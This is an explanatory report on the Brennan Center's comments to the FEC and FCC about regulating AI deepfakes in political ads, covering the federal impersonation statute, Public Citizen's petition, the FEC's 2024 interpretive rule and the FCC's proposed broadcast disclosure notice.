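# The Brennan Center for Justice on federal rules for AI in political ads, 2023–2024

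## The law on impersonating a campaign and the petition to apply it to AI

In 2023 and 2024, two US federal agencies considered rules for political ads made with generative AI, software that produces realistic images, voices and video from a short instruction. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) received a petition to apply a 1974 ban on impersonating rival campaigns to deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic images, audio or video of a person saying or doing something they did not. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed requiring on-air notices for radio and television ads with AI-generated content. The Brennan Center for Justice filed comments supporting action at both agencies. Members of Congress had introduced several bills on deepfakes in campaign ads, but none had become law, so both efforts depended on how broadly older statutes could be interpreted.

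The Brennan Center is a nonpartisan law and policy institute at New York University School of Law. Its staff work on voting rights, election administration and money in politics, and have long argued that voters should know who pays for the ads they see. In *How AI Puts Elections at Risk*, which the center published in June 2023, Mekela Panditharatne and Noah Giansiracusa described a fake recording in which the Chicago mayoral candidate Paul Vallas seemed to shrug off police killings. It went viral just before the city's February primary. They wanted only disclosure rules from the FEC, covering the full range of online political ads, including posts by paid influencers, who might spread AI-generated material.

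By the end of 2023 the Center's position was more definite. In November, Norden asked the Senate in his *AI Insight Forum* statement (2023) to require campaigns and other paid political advertisers to label substantially misleading AI-generated depictions of candidates and events. Weiner and Norden set out the fullest version of the position in *Regulating AI Deepfakes and Synthetic Media in the Political Arena* (December 2023). They put labels first because courts judge disclosure rules more leniently than bans. But viewers miss labels and editors can remove them, so Weiner and Norden also favored banning a few kinds of content, such as fakes that mislead people about when or where to vote. They saw a strong case for banning deepfakes of candidates spread by their opponents as well, which is roughly what the FEC petition covered. They thought any rule needed exceptions for parody and the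 press.

### Two agencies with different powers

The FEC and the FCC each regulate only part of political advertising. The FEC administers the Federal Election Campaign Act (FECA), the main US campaign finance law, and enforces it in civil cases. Its rules apply to the candidates, parties and political committees that raise and spend money to win federal elections, and to their donors. The FCC licenses radio and television stations and oversees cable and satellite services, so its rules on political programming apply to the companies that carry an ad, not to the campaign that made it. For example, broadcasters must keep a public record of political ad purchases, called a political file.

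The two bodies also vote differently. The FCC has five seats, of which one party may hold three, and decides by simple majority, so the President's party can normally act without the other party's votes. The FEC has six commissioners, whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms. According to the FEC's *Leadership and structure* page, the law allows no more than three commissioners from one party and requires four votes for any official action, to encourage nonpartisan decisions. The concern is that a party in control of the campaign regulator could use it against its opponents. Under the four-vote rule, neither party can open an investigation or write a regulation without at least one vote from outside the party.

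Because the FEC needs four votes to act, a proposal that splits its six commissioners 3–3 fails. The FEC also can't make rules or enforce the law unless at least four commissioners are in office, which is its quorum.

### What section 30124 bans

The law at issue is section 30124 of title 52, headed *Fraudulent misrepresentation of campaign authority* in the U.S. Code (2021). As the words "campaign authority" indicate, the offense is lying about whom one speaks for.

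The ban on impersonating a campaign grew out of Watergate. Richard Nixon's 1972 campaign ran fake ads in the name of Edmund Muskie, a Democratic senator running for president, that expressed support for the Cuban government. Harvard Law School's Cyberlaw Clinic and Election Law Clinic (2023) recounted the episode in a comment to the FEC and said that Senator Birch Bayh cited such tactics as the reason for the ban when he introduced it in 1974. The Senate's Watergate committee recommended a broad prohibition that would make it unlawful for "any individual" to pose fraudulently as a candidate's representative in order to interfere with an election. FEC commissioners Allen Dickerson and James Trainor quoted that recommendation in a 2021 statement, which is appended to Public Citizen's *Second Submission* (2023), the advocacy group's petition to apply the ban to AI.

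The ban Congress enacted on October 15, 1974 was narrower, applying only to candidates for federal office and their employees and agents. According to the notes at OpenJurist, it began as section 617 of the federal criminal code, and lawmakers later moved it to the title on Congress. There it became section 441h, the number older FEC documents use. The same words are now section 30124(a).

Subsection (a) bars candidates and their employees or agents from fraudulently presenting themselves, or a group they control, as "speaking or writing or otherwise acting for" another candidate or party. The misrepresentation must also be "on a matter which is damaging" to the impersonated candidate or party. A second clause bars the same people from joining, or conspiring to join, a scheme to do this. A candidate who lies about an opponent's voting record in an ad under his own name does not break the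 rule, because he has not pretended to speak for anyone else.

The FEC explained what "damaging" means when it reissued its regulation on the subject in 2002. Its example in the Federal Register (2002) was a candidate who distributes letters containing statements harmful to an opponent and attributes them to that opponent. The term also covers actions and messages intended to suppress votes for the person impersonated. There can be a violation even if the victim wins the election, because the FEC presumes harm from the nature of the communication and requires no proof that the deception worked or caused financial loss. The commissioners reasoned that if the law required proof of actual damage, as the common law of fraud does, Congress would not have needed to specify that the matter must be damaging.

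"Fraudulently" is harder to define, and most of its meaning comes from the FEC's own cases. Lee Goodman, then a commissioner, collected them in a 2018 policy statement, which Public Citizen appended to its petition. In one case, the National Republican Congressional Committee sent out a flyer, supposedly written by a candidate, telling constituents about his own wasteful spending in Washington. The FEC agreed that this was a misrepresentation but found no violation, because the flyer was satire and its makers had no intent to deceive. An accurate disclaimer, the notice in an ad that names who paid for it, will also usually defeat an accusation. But in another case, four commissioners thought that a small notice on an envelope flap could not excuse a letter on fictitious letterhead that was supposedly from the Orange County Democrats.

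The FEC has not been wholly consistent about whether fraud requires reliance. Its analysis of the satirical flyer listed the reader's justified reliance on the falsehood as a key element. In its Federal Register explanation, however, it cited a Supreme Court decision, *Neder v. United States*, for the view that laws against schemes to defraud need no proof of reliance, and it treated the scheme clauses of this ban as such laws. It has consistently required intent to deceive, and the petition's exceptions for parody and labeled content follow from that requirement.

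Subsection (b) came much later and covers fraudulent fundraising. Through the 1990s, candidates complained that strangers were raising funds in their names and keeping the money. The FEC could do nothing, since the strangers were not working for any candidate. In its annual reports for 1997 through 2000, it asked Congress to change the law, and Congress did so in the Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act of 2002. Subsection (b) bars any person from fraudulently claiming to act for a candidate or party to solicit contributions or donations. The solicitation need not damage the candidate. In a typical violation from the 2004 election, a website copied pages from John Kerry's official site and carried a notice that John Kerry for President had paid for and authorized it.

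Even for fundraisers, the lie has to be about identity. The 2021 statement by Dickerson and Trainor concerned David Garrett, who had registered a joke committee called Americans for Sensible Solutions PAC, took in $432.47 from supporters of real candidates, and spent it on things like parking and restaurants. The FEC's lawyers wanted to proceed against Garrett personally under subsection (b). The two commissioners refused because, although he had misled donors about where their money would go, the solicitations carried his committee's own name.

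Neither (a) nor (b) covers an outsider who attributes false words to a candidate to sway votes rather than raise money, which leaves a large gap. Two episodes from the Republican primary in 2023 show who (a) covers. Governor Ron DeSantis's campaign posted AI-generated images of Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, the public health official whom many Republican voters disliked for his role in Covid policy. As a campaign, it was the kind of actor that (a) covers, whether or not the images broke the rule. In July a PAC supporting DeSantis ran an ad with a synthetic version of Trump's voice, which Harvard Law School's Cyberlaw Clinic and Election Law Clinic cited to the FEC as an example. (a) did not apply to the PAC unless it was acting as the campaign's agent. The same is true of super PACs in general, which may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate their spending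 with a candidate.

### What Public Citizen asked for

Public Citizen filed its first petition in May 2023. A petition for rulemaking is a formal request from the public that an agency write or change a rule. The FEC usually responds first by announcing that it has received the petition and inviting comments, which doesn't commit the commissioners to anything. On June 22, they deadlocked 3–3 over whether to make the announcement.

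Commissioners on both sides of the tied vote questioned the FEC's power over deepfake campaign ads. Roll Call's *FEC deadlocks on whether to govern deepfake campaign ads* reported that Dickerson said the agency had none. He said the only frauds it could police were one candidate's agent posing as another's and fundraisers claiming a false affiliation. Dara Lindenbaum, who chaired the commission, said she shared the doubt. She still cast one of the three votes to take comments, hoping that people who did not usually write to the FEC might have ideas that would help it or Congress. Robert Weissman, Public Citizen's president, called the outcome "a shocking failure even for a notoriously feckless agency."

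Commissioners had also raised the technical objection that the petition did not name the regulation Public Citizen wanted to change. Within three weeks, the group fixed this in a second version, dated July 13, which identified the regulation as 11 CFR 110.16. That regulation repeats section 30124 almost word for word. Public Citizen asked the FEC to amend paragraph (a) and to issue guidance to the same effect. The amendment would specify that the law's restrictions and penalties apply when candidates or their agents fraudulently misrepresent other candidates or parties through "deliberately false AI-generated content in campaign ads or other communications." They would not apply if the communication clearly and conspicuously disclosed that AI had generated the content and that the content did not represent real events.

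Public Citizen included the exception for labeled content in its proposed wording, but not the one for parody. The parody exception appears earlier in the petition, in a passage on the reach of the existing law, where Public Citizen reasoned that a parody involves no fraud if its purpose and effect are not to deceive voters. In the same passage, it limited the ban to "deepfakes or similar communications," which leaves ordinary uses of AI in campaigning unaffected. The proposed label also differs from the disclaimer that federal law already requires on many political ads, because it would tell viewers that the scene never happened rather than who paid for the ad.

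The proposed rule was narrower than the attention it received suggested. It would have added no new category of offender, so it would not have applied to PACs or private citizens who were not working for a candidate. It covered "other communications" as well as "campaign ads," so it would have applied to a video that a campaign posted for free. However, its wording was tied to AI and did not mention cheapfakes, deceptive media made with simpler tools such as photo editing or dubbing. Weiner and Norden thought regulation should cover both, and pointed out that some of the best-known fakes of 2020, including a video altered to make House Speaker Nancy Pelosi appear drunk, had involved no AI. They also wanted to regulate more people than the petition did, with label requirements for anyone who paid for a campaign ad.

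On August 10, the commissioners voted unanimously to seek comments on the second version of the petition, in which Public Citizen had resolved the technical objection. The vote did not settle the doubt about the agency's authority. In its August 16 notice, *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2023), the FEC stated that it would not consider the merits until the comment period had closed. It set a deadline of October 16 and received more than 2,000 comments, including the Brennan Center's.

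## The Brennan Center's case to the FEC and the FEC's answer

The Brennan Center filed its comment on October 16, 2023, the last day of the comment period, and urged the commissioners to grant the petition and start writing a rule. It asked for updated rules on deliberately deceptive AI content that impersonates candidates, both in their rivals' campaign ads and in fundraising appeals by third parties (Brennan Center, 2023). The fundraising request went beyond the petition and meant that the Center was asking the FEC to address AI under both halves of section 30124.

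The Center argued that FECA gave the FEC authority over important parts of the problem, but acknowledged that comprehensive regulation would probably take an act of Congress. Five days earlier, Public Citizen (2023) had conceded that an FEC rule would not stop abuses by outside groups. It still thought a limited rule worthwhile because a federal candidate, DeSantis, had already distributed deepfakes when his campaign posted the images of Trump hugging Fauci.

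### Two readings of acting "on behalf of" a rival

The dispute over the petition was about what section 30124(a) means by "speaking or writing or otherwise acting for or on behalf of" another candidate, and opponents mostly did not defend deepfakes. The law firm Holtzman Vogel told the FEC that "not everything that seems wrong or immoral is prohibited by that statute," and that people who wanted a new law should go to Congress, as quoted in Truthout's *FEC Faces Calls to Regulate Deceptive AI in Campaign Ads*.

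Supporters of the petition thought that a campaign fraudulently speaks for its opponent when it makes a fake video of him talking, because viewers take the words as his own. On this reading, the fraud is the deception about whose words they are, even if viewers know which campaign posted the video.

The Republican National Committee replied that the law prohibits only impersonation, not deception in general, according to The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* (2024). Sean Cooksey, the Republican who chaired the FEC in 2024, took the same view. He wrote in *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey on Notification of Disposition* that the fraud has to concern the source of the message. In his view, a campaign may distort or even fabricate an opponent's statements and generally stay within the law, as long as a proper disclaimer identifies who is behind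 the ad. He thought a deepfake of an opponent was closer to defamation, which is a matter for state courts.

The Trump–Fauci images show how much depends on the choice. Bloomberg Law's *Election Commission Takes Step Toward Campaign Deepfake Rules* (2023) reported that forensic experts judged them almost certainly deepfakes. The DeSantis campaign released them, and they could plausibly hurt Trump with Republican primary voters, so supporters of the petition would call this a violation if the campaign meant to deceive people. But Trump says nothing in the pictures, so supporters have to rely on the words "otherwise acting for" and argue that faking a picture of his conduct amounts to acting on his behalf. A cloned voice would fit the statute better. The Republican National Committee used the same images to argue that the DeSantis campaign had not broken the law so long as it did not impersonate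 Trump or claim to act for his campaign.

Cooksey supported his reading with two past FEC cases. In the first, the campaign of Gloria Matta Tuchman, a Republican running for the House in California in 2000, had mailed the Orange County Democrats letter to attack her Democratic opponent. The FEC found reason to believe that the campaign had broken the ban by disguising the letter's source. In the second, which the FEC analyzed in 2014, a website had attacked Sam Aanestad, a rival of the California candidate Doug LaMalfa. The FEC accepted that Aanestad was the candidate the site "damaged," but it found no violation because nothing on the site suggested that he was its source.

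By that standard, the Trump–Fauci images are lawful. The DeSantis campaign released them as its own attack on Trump, which makes them like the website about Aanestad. The DeSantis campaign would have repeated what Tuchman's campaign did only if it had released them under the name of the Trump campaign or some other candidate or party.

These cases do not quite settle the question, though, because neither was about a realistic fake of a candidate's own words or actions. The closest is the National Republican Congressional Committee flyer that attributed invented words to a candidate, but there the FEC could point to both satire and a disclaimer. The FEC's own example from 2002, a candidate who distributes damaging letters and attributes them to an opponent, supports both sides. The letters mislead recipients about who wrote them and who sent them, while a deepfake in an ad with an accurate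 disclaimer misleads viewers only about who spoke. The cases Cooksey cited do not establish whether that is enough when the campaign intends the fake to fool people.

Cooksey has the stronger textual argument. The offender must misrepresent *himself* as acting for someone else, and a campaign that puts its own name on an ad has not obviously done so. But under his reading, the ban would do little about deepfakes, because a campaign could release a very convincing fake and usually avoid the ban by accurately stating who paid for it.

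He also drew on court decisions and on bills in Congress. In 2010 a federal court in Texas ruled against the founder of the Republican Victory Committee, who had raised nearly $50,000 by passing the group off as an official representative of the Republican Party. This was a fundraising case under subsection (b) and involved clear impersonation, so it fits the narrow reading but does not rule out the broader one.

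Cooksey thought the bills showed that the FEC lacked the power their sponsors wanted to give it. The Senate's Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would have barred any person from knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated media to influence an election or solicit funds. The House's Candidate Voice Fraud Prohibition Act dealt with AI imitations of candidates' voices. The REAL Political Advertisements Act would have had the FEC define AI-generated content and design disclaimers for it. Dickerson had made a related point in June 2023, when he told colleagues that the FEC, with his full support, had asked Congress for wider authority, as Roll Call reported. The bills are weaker evidence for Cooksey's view than they first appear, because all of them went well beyond the petition. Two would have applied to "any person," and the third would have created a new kind of disclaimer.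 Congress could therefore have needed to pass them even if section 30124 already covered deepfakes by candidates.

### Expertise, evidence and the First Amendment

Cooksey gave other grounds for rejecting the petition and thought each was sufficient. He argued that the FEC had no technical expertise in AI and almost nothing to base a rule on. It had handled no enforcement cases or advisory opinion requests involving AI, and he saw little use of the technology in federal campaigns outside a few well-publicized incidents. He also noted that technology companies were already developing watermarks and detection tools. In his view, a clumsy rule could discourage cheap and useful ways of campaigning, and would most burden the campaigns with the least money to spend on compliance.

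Doctored images were also not new, he said. In 1950, Senator Joseph McCarthy's staff circulated a composite photograph of Senator Millard Tydings talking with the former leader of the American Communist Party. People quickly recognized it as a fake, but Tydings still lost his seat, which suggests that exposing a fake may not undo the damage.

On the day Cooksey published his statement, the Brennan Center (2024) described the same election to the FCC with much more concern than he had. Its examples included robocalls that used a clone of President Biden's voice to discourage people in New Hampshire from voting, and AI images that Trump circulated to suggest falsely that Taylor Swift had endorsed him. These examples are evidence against the claim that the danger was mostly theoretical, but they offer less support for an FEC rule. Trump was a candidate, but Swift was not, so section 30124(a)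 would not have applied to a fake endorsement from her on either reading. Several of the Center's other examples came from super PACs, which are generally outside the ban.

Cooksey preferred to judge cases as they arose, which can be slow. In one of his own precedents, Tuchman ran in 2000, and the commissioners published their reasons in April 2004. A decision that comes years after the vote does not help voters who saw a deepfake in the last week of a campaign, and campaigns have to guess what is allowed until someone brings the first case.

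Ellen Weintraub, the Democratic vice chair, objected on similar grounds. According to The Regulatory Review's summary of her statement, she accepted that the statute limited the agency but thought it could have had a rule in place before the November 2024 election if it had moved faster. Even within those limits, she argued, the FEC could have said how it would recognize fraudulent misrepresentation, what effect a disclaimer has, and whether a deepfake must be "deliberately deceptive" to break the law. She had experience with the problem as one of the four commissioners who signed the statement on the Tuchman letter.

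Cooksey argued that a ban on deceptive AI ads would restrict political speech based on its content, so courts would apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding constitutional test. To pass, a rule must be narrowly tailored to its purpose. He expected even a rule that stayed within section 30124(a) to fail because the government could use a less restrictive method, such as disclosure.

Public Citizen's petition had partly met this objection by exempting labeled content, so a campaign could have avoided the ban by adding a label. Courts might still have objected to the penalty for omitting the label, but the proposal was much closer to a disclosure rule than Cooksey's description suggests. In a joint comment, the nonpartisan groups Campaign Legal Center and Protect Democracy (2023) went further and argued that a rule against fraud in campaign communications would serve First Amendment values.

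The Institute for Free Speech, which opposed the petition, thought that the FEC could not reliably tell when a message was intentionally damaging. For example, to see why the images of Trump hugging Fauci would hurt Trump, an official would have to know a good deal about how Republican voters saw Fauci. The Institute doubted that courts would uphold a finding that depended on so much context. It also feared that the difficulty of separating misrepresentation from parody would make people afraid to speak. These difficulties are real, but the FEC already faces them under the 1974 law. It has to decide whether a forged letter is damaging, and it had already distinguished satire from fraud in the case of the congressional committee's flyer.

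### The decisions of September 19, 2024

The FEC took almost a year after the comment period to decide. The FEC's *September 19, 2024 open meeting* (2024) lists a first draft from August 8 by the three Republicans, Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor. The commissioners postponed it at two meetings that month. On September 10, Dickerson and Trainor joined two Democrats, Lindenbaum and Shana Broussard, in proposing a new draft decision on the petition and an interpretive rule, which is an agency's statement of how it reads existing law. The compromise's four sponsors were enough to pass it.

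The commissioners adopted both documents on September 19. In *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI* (2024), Jason Torchinsky and Oliver Roberts, lawyers at Holtzman Vogel, reported that each passed 5–1. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Created Political Ad Use Limited by Decades-Old Law, FEC Says* (2024) gave the same count for the interpretive rule and named Weintraub as the only opponent. The FEC's press release (2024) confirms that both passed but doesn't include the vote counts. Torchinsky and Roberts also described an earlier 3–1 vote against a rulemaking, with two abstentions. Any official action requires four votes, so the 5–1 vote must have been the one that disposed of the petition.

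In its notice rejecting the petition, the FEC gave a much narrower reason than Cooksey, who made his broader arguments in a separate statement of his own. The FEC reasoned that the statute is "technology neutral" and already applies to every means of committing the fraud it describes, including AI, so it would apply the law to particular technologies case by case. It did not declare that it lacked authority over deepfakes.

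The interpretive rule is guidance based on the same reasoning. Its main effect is to confirm that using AI is no defense. A campaign that impersonates a rival breaks the law whether it uses a cloned voice, a forged signature or a physically altered photograph. The guidance therefore covers cheapfakes, which the petition had left out. It also applies to fundraising fraud under subsection (b), so the Center got an answer on both situations it had raised, but not the binding rule it had asked for.

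The FEC wrote that the legal question is whether a person "fraudulently holds himself or herself out" as acting for another candidate or party. This sounds like Cooksey's test, since it concerns who the speaker claims to be. But the guidance does not settle the main dispute, which is whether a campaign does this when it makes a fake opponent speak in an ad that carries the campaign's own name. It also leaves out the points Weintraub wanted answered. According to Torchinsky and Roberts, Cooksey warned the press at the meeting not to misinterpret the document as a new restriction on AI.

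The guidance is not binding because the FEC issued it as an interpretive rule. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies work, an agency that wants to create new duties must normally publish a proposed rule and consider comments on it. An interpretive rule creates no duties, so an agency may issue one without these steps. The FEC stated that the guidance does not bind the commission or the public, or change anyone's rights. Section 30124 still binds candidates and fundraisers, but the FEC would have to prove a violation of the statute, and commissioners in a later case could depart from the guidance.

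### How the commissioners, Public Citizen and the Center took it

Lindenbaum and Broussard (2024), in *Statement of Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana M. Broussard on Interpretive Rule*, welcomed the result as a bipartisan step that gave campaigns clarity before the election. But they called it "a small piece of the puzzle" and looked to Congress and the states for more. They cited research by Norden and two colleagues at the Brennan Center for their claim that more than a dozen states had passed laws on AI in campaign ads in 2024 alone. They also doubted that rules of this kind would ever stop foreign governments and other rogue actors, who are less likely than a candidate to obey a disclaimer requirement.

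Public Citizen condemned the outcome in *FEC Inaction Betrays its Mission, Leaves Elections Vulnerable*, where co-president Robert Weissman said the FEC had adopted "a compromised position" rather than a compromise. Co-president Lisa Gilbert acknowledged that the agency had reaffirmed the law against fraudulent election material made by any means, but said this was not action. The Republicans could not have produced this outcome alone. Common Dreams' *'Spineless': Democracy Watchdog Condemns FEC Refusal to Act on Election Deepfakes* reported that Lindenbaum and Broussard had declined to support the petition and helped write the alternative, while Weintraub backed the petition.

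The two camps disagreed more about whether a restatement of the law was useful than about what the FEC had done. Public Citizen believed the statute already covers deepfakes by candidates. If it does, a restatement is useful only if it makes that clear, and the FEC's restatement did not.

In its comment to the FCC that same day, the Brennan Center wrote that, based on the new guidance, FEC rules likely covered deepfakes only when one candidate pretends to be acting on behalf of another or when someone uses a candidate's likeness or identity for fundraising. It called this prohibition "relatively narrow." The year before, the Center had emphasized the important parts of the problem that the FEC could address. Now it had good reason to stress the limits, because it was trying to persuade another agency that the FEC had left most of the problem unaddressed. The two positions are compatible because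 the Center had never claimed that section 30124 covered most political deepfakes. It did not say in the FCC comment whether a deepfake of an opponent counts as pretending to act on his behalf.

### Congress and the FEC since the decision

The Center had said all along that a full solution would probably have to come from Congress. The Senate Rules Committee had approved several bipartisan bills on AI in elections earlier in 2024. In the week of the FEC's decision, Representatives Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Brian Fitzpatrick, a Republican, introduced another with colleagues. Schiff called it "modest," and the two acknowledged that it had little chance, but they hoped to attach it to legislation that Congress had to pass. Congress enacted none of these bills before its term ended in January 2025, so they lapsed.

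The FEC lost its quorum in May 2025 and could no longer apply existing law to AI cases one at a time. It also could not have opened a rulemaking when Representatives Mike Lawler and Josh Gottheimer sent it a request about AI in July 2026. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026) reported that the FEC was down to two members by October, weeks before the midterm elections.

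President Trump nominated two Republican lawyers, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, to fill vacant FEC seats. The Senate Rules Committee advanced them on a party-line vote on December 1, 2026, according to Greenwood (2026) in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*. On December 7, Greenwood (2026) reported in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* that the full Senate was due to vote that evening on a package of more than 100 nominees, including both lawyers. Issue One, a campaign finance reform group, released its statement *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months* before the vote, despite the headline. If both nominees were confirmed, the FEC would have four members, and a single commissioner could block a new rule on deepfakes or an enforcement case under the existing one.

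## The FCC's proposed notice for AI in broadcast ads and the changes the Center wanted

Jessica Rosenworcel, the Democrat who chaired the FCC, announced her plan for AI disclosures on May 22, 2024, while the FEC was still considering Public Citizen's petition. The FCC's *Chairwoman Rosenworcel Unveils First Step in New AI Transparency Effort* (2024) stressed that the plan would only require stations to disclose AI content and would not ban it. The commissioners adopted the proposal in July by a 3–2 party-line vote, according to the law firm Pillsbury, and released it on July 25 as document FCC 24-74. It was a notice of proposed rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a draft rule and asks for comments before deciding, so stations had no new duties yet.

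The FCC published the draft in the Federal Register on August 5, 2024. It applied to many more advertisers than the FEC petition did. It covered ads by or for candidates for any public office, as well as issue ads, which it defined as other paid messages about any political matter or controversial public issue. An attack ad with AI content would therefore have needed a notice even if it came from a super PAC with no ties to a campaign.

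The duties would have applied to radio and television stations and to US studios that send programs to foreign stations for broadcast back into the country. They would also have applied to cable operators and satellite TV and radio companies, but only for channels whose programming those companies control. Swenson (2024) reported in *FCC introduces effectively toothless proposal that would regulate AI everywhere except streaming* that the proposal did not cover online or streaming ads. Rosenworcel's spokesperson told Swenson that the plan went as far as the FCC's jurisdiction allowed.

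### What a station would have had to do

When a station agreed to air a political ad, it would have had to tell the buyer about the notice requirement and ask in writing whether the ad contained AI-generated content. If the buyer said yes, the station would have aired a standard notice immediately before or during the ad, stating that AI had generated all or part of the information in it. Radio stations would have read the notice aloud. Television stations could have done the same or shown it as text for at least four seconds, in letters at least 4 percent of the picture's height. The station would also have put the notice in its online political file, so anyone could check which ads contained AI content.

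The FCC expected stations to rely on what buyers told them. It had not decided what a station should do if a buyer failed to answer, or if a credible third party reported AI content that the buyer had not disclosed. Ads inside network programs also posed a difficulty, because the local station has no contact with the buyer and may be unable to insert a notice. The FCC also asked whether to limit the rules to the 60 days before a primary and the 90 days before a general election.

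The FCC's definition of AI-generated content covered any picture, sound or footage "generated using computational technology or other machine-based system" that depicted a person's appearance, speech or conduct, or an event or situation. It specifically included AI voices that sound human and AI actors who look human, and it applied whether or not the content was misleading. A candidate who used AI to deliver her own message in Spanish, in her own voice, would have needed the same notice as one who faked an opponent's confession, even though the FCC itself cited multilingual ads as one benefit of AI.

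### The Center's evidence of harm

The Brennan Center filed its comment on September 19, the day the FEC adopted its interpretive rule. Daniel Weiner, Yasmin Abusaif and Eric Petry signed it. They supported the proposal and described political deepfakes spreading well beyond the US presidential race. In Argentina, a leading presidential candidate's campaign had circulated a deepfake of his opponent endorsing the sale of human organs. In Slovakia, a fake recording released just before the vote appeared to capture a candidate for prime minister plotting election fraud, and the Center thought it might have helped sway a close result.

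Most of the Center's examples spread online or by phone, where the proposed notice would not have appeared. The Center identified only one as a television ad, the pro-DeSantis super PAC's ad with an AI version of Trump's voice. The National Association of Broadcasters (2024), which opposed the rule, pointed out that the FCC had not identified any deepfakes on broadcast stations, and argued that broadcast ads are harder to share and easier to take down than online posts. The Center noted that traditional media still received more than 70 percent of political ad spending. That spending is a good reason to care about broadcast ads, but it does not show that many contained deepfakes.

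The Center also worried about the "liar's dividend," a term coined by the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron. As people grow used to deepfakes, a politician caught on a genuine recording can more plausibly dismiss it as fake. The Center thought this especially dangerous for elections, because officials can rebut conspiracy theories about voting only if the public believes the accurate information they provide.

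A politician can still disown a real recording when ads carry a notice about AI content, and a vague notice could make this problem worse. Fergusson (2024), in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (EPIC, a research group), warned that advertisers could exploit the FCC's wording by combining a real recording with inconspicuous AI material. Viewers who saw the notice could then wrongly conclude that the recording was fake.

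The Center acknowledged that campaigns also have legitimate uses for AI content. It can make political messages more inventive, and it has helped opposition figures under repressive governments reach their supporters. The Center therefore did not think the United States should necessarily try to eliminate such content from politics, but it wanted voters to know enough to interpret what they saw.

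### The changes it asked for

The Center's main concern was that the FCC's definition was too broad in one respect and too narrow in another. It agreed with other commenters that requiring a notice on every ad with any element of AI would produce so many notices that they would mean almost nothing. It wanted to require notices only for content generated or substantially modified in a way that would mislead a reasonable viewer or listener, by giving them an understanding of the depicted speech or events that differed substantially from what had actually taken place.

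The Center also wanted the rule to cover cheapfakes, as Weiner and Norden had recommended the year before. The National Association of Broadcasters likewise complained that the draft left out cheapfakes, and cited two experiments by Michael Hameleers in which participants found political deepfakes less credible than similar cheapfakes. But the broadcasters saw this as a reason to abandon a technology-based rule rather than widen it.

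These changes required a new notice, and the Brennan Center suggested one stating that AI or other technical means had been used to substantially manipulate information in the message. The FCC's version would have been false for a dubbed video made without AI. Viewers also could not have learned from it whether the use of AI affected anything important.

Finally, the Center wanted stations to keep on file a policy requiring advertisers to answer truthfully when asked about manipulated content. The FCC's draft required stations to ask but not to have such a policy.

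The Center pointed to laws in California and New York as models. The California law, as reproduced by FindLaw, restricts deceptive media about candidates in the 60 days before an election unless the media carries a label saying it has been manipulated. It covers only media that would falsely appear authentic to a reasonable person and give that person a "fundamentally different understanding" of the content than the unaltered original would. The law applies whether or not the media was made with AI. It was due to expire on January 1, 2027, unless the legislature extended it.

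New York's law, in the State Senate's *Political communication*, requires a label on realistic media, made with AI or any other technology, that depicts something that did not happen or significantly alters something that did. Both states exempt satire and parody. The Center did not ask the FCC for this exemption, but under its test an obvious joke would usually not need a notice, because a reasonable viewer would not take it as fact.

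California and New York also exempt stations that are paid to air deceptive media, though New York does so only if the station has its own disclaimer requirements and has given them to the buyer. This condition was the Center's model for its policy on truthful answers. The Center was thus asking the FCC to apply a version of the states' test to businesses that the states had largely exempted.

### Did the FCC's definition already cover cheapfakes?

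The FCC probably did not intend its definition to cover cheapfakes. It described Photoshop as a tool that people used before AI, and its proposed notice referred only to AI. Read literally, the definition might still have covered some cheapfakes, because Photoshop is "computational technology" and the general part of the definition does not mention AI. But a slowed or dubbed video is altered real footage, which is hard to describe as "generated" by a computer.

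The word "generated" also matters to the complaint that the definition was too broad. Pillsbury, whose lawyers represented state broadcasters' associations in the proceeding, warned that an ad would need a notice even if AI had only adjusted the contrast. The AAPC, a trade group for political consultants, gave color retouching and basic video editing as examples. These warnings are right only if "generated" includes editing. In *FCC Proposal on AI-Generated Content in Political Advertisements*, Public Citizen said the FCC could fairly read the definition more narrowly, but it still wanted clearer wording. The Center's test largely avoids the dispute because it depends on how far the content misleads people, not on which tool produced it.

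### Three ads under the two versions

The three ads below illustrate the differences. The first aired, the second is an example from the National Association of Broadcasters, and the third is a well-known cheapfake, treated here as if a campaign had put it on television.

| Ad | FCC draft | Center's version |
|---|---|---|
| AI copy of Trump's voice reads a post he really wrote | Notice | Unclear |
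| AI-made children play while a narrator describes a candidate's environmental policy | Notice | No notice |
| Real footage of Nancy Pelosi, slowed without AI so that she seems drunk | Probably no notice | Notice |

Never Back Down, the super PAC supporting DeSantis, released the Trump ad in July 2023. Trump had attacked Iowa's governor, Kim Reynolds, on Truth Social for staying neutral in the Republican primary. The 30-second television spot defended her, according to CBS News' *Super PAC supporting DeSantis targets Trump in Iowa*. A Trump-like voice said he had endorsed Reynolds when she was behind and didn't invite her to events. The group confirmed to Lead Stories that it had used technology to voice Trump's July 10 post (*Pro-DeSantis PAC Ad Does NOT Use Real Recording Of Donald Trump's Voice*, 2023).

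The ad would clearly have needed a notice under the FCC's draft, since a human-sounding AI voice was one of the FCC's examples. Under the Center's test, the answer depends on what counts as a substantially different understanding. PolitiFact noted that viewers would not know that Trump had never said the words aloud, and a Trump adviser called the ad an attempt to deceive the public. But the words were Trump's, and the ad showed the text of the post on screen as the voice read it, according to The Gazette's *Ron DeSantis-aligned PAC uses AI-generated Trump voice in new ad* (2023), so an attentive viewer could have worked out where they came from.

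The Center listed this ad among its examples of harmful deepfakes, so it presumably wanted such ads to carry a notice. Of its two model statutes, New York's would probably require a label, because the ad realistically depicts Trump making a statement he never made aloud, while California's probably would not, because hearing the post does not give people a fundamentally different idea of what he wrote. The Center's wording falls between the two. It compares the ad with "what actually took place," roughly as New York's law does, but its test, like California's, is how far the viewer's understanding differs.

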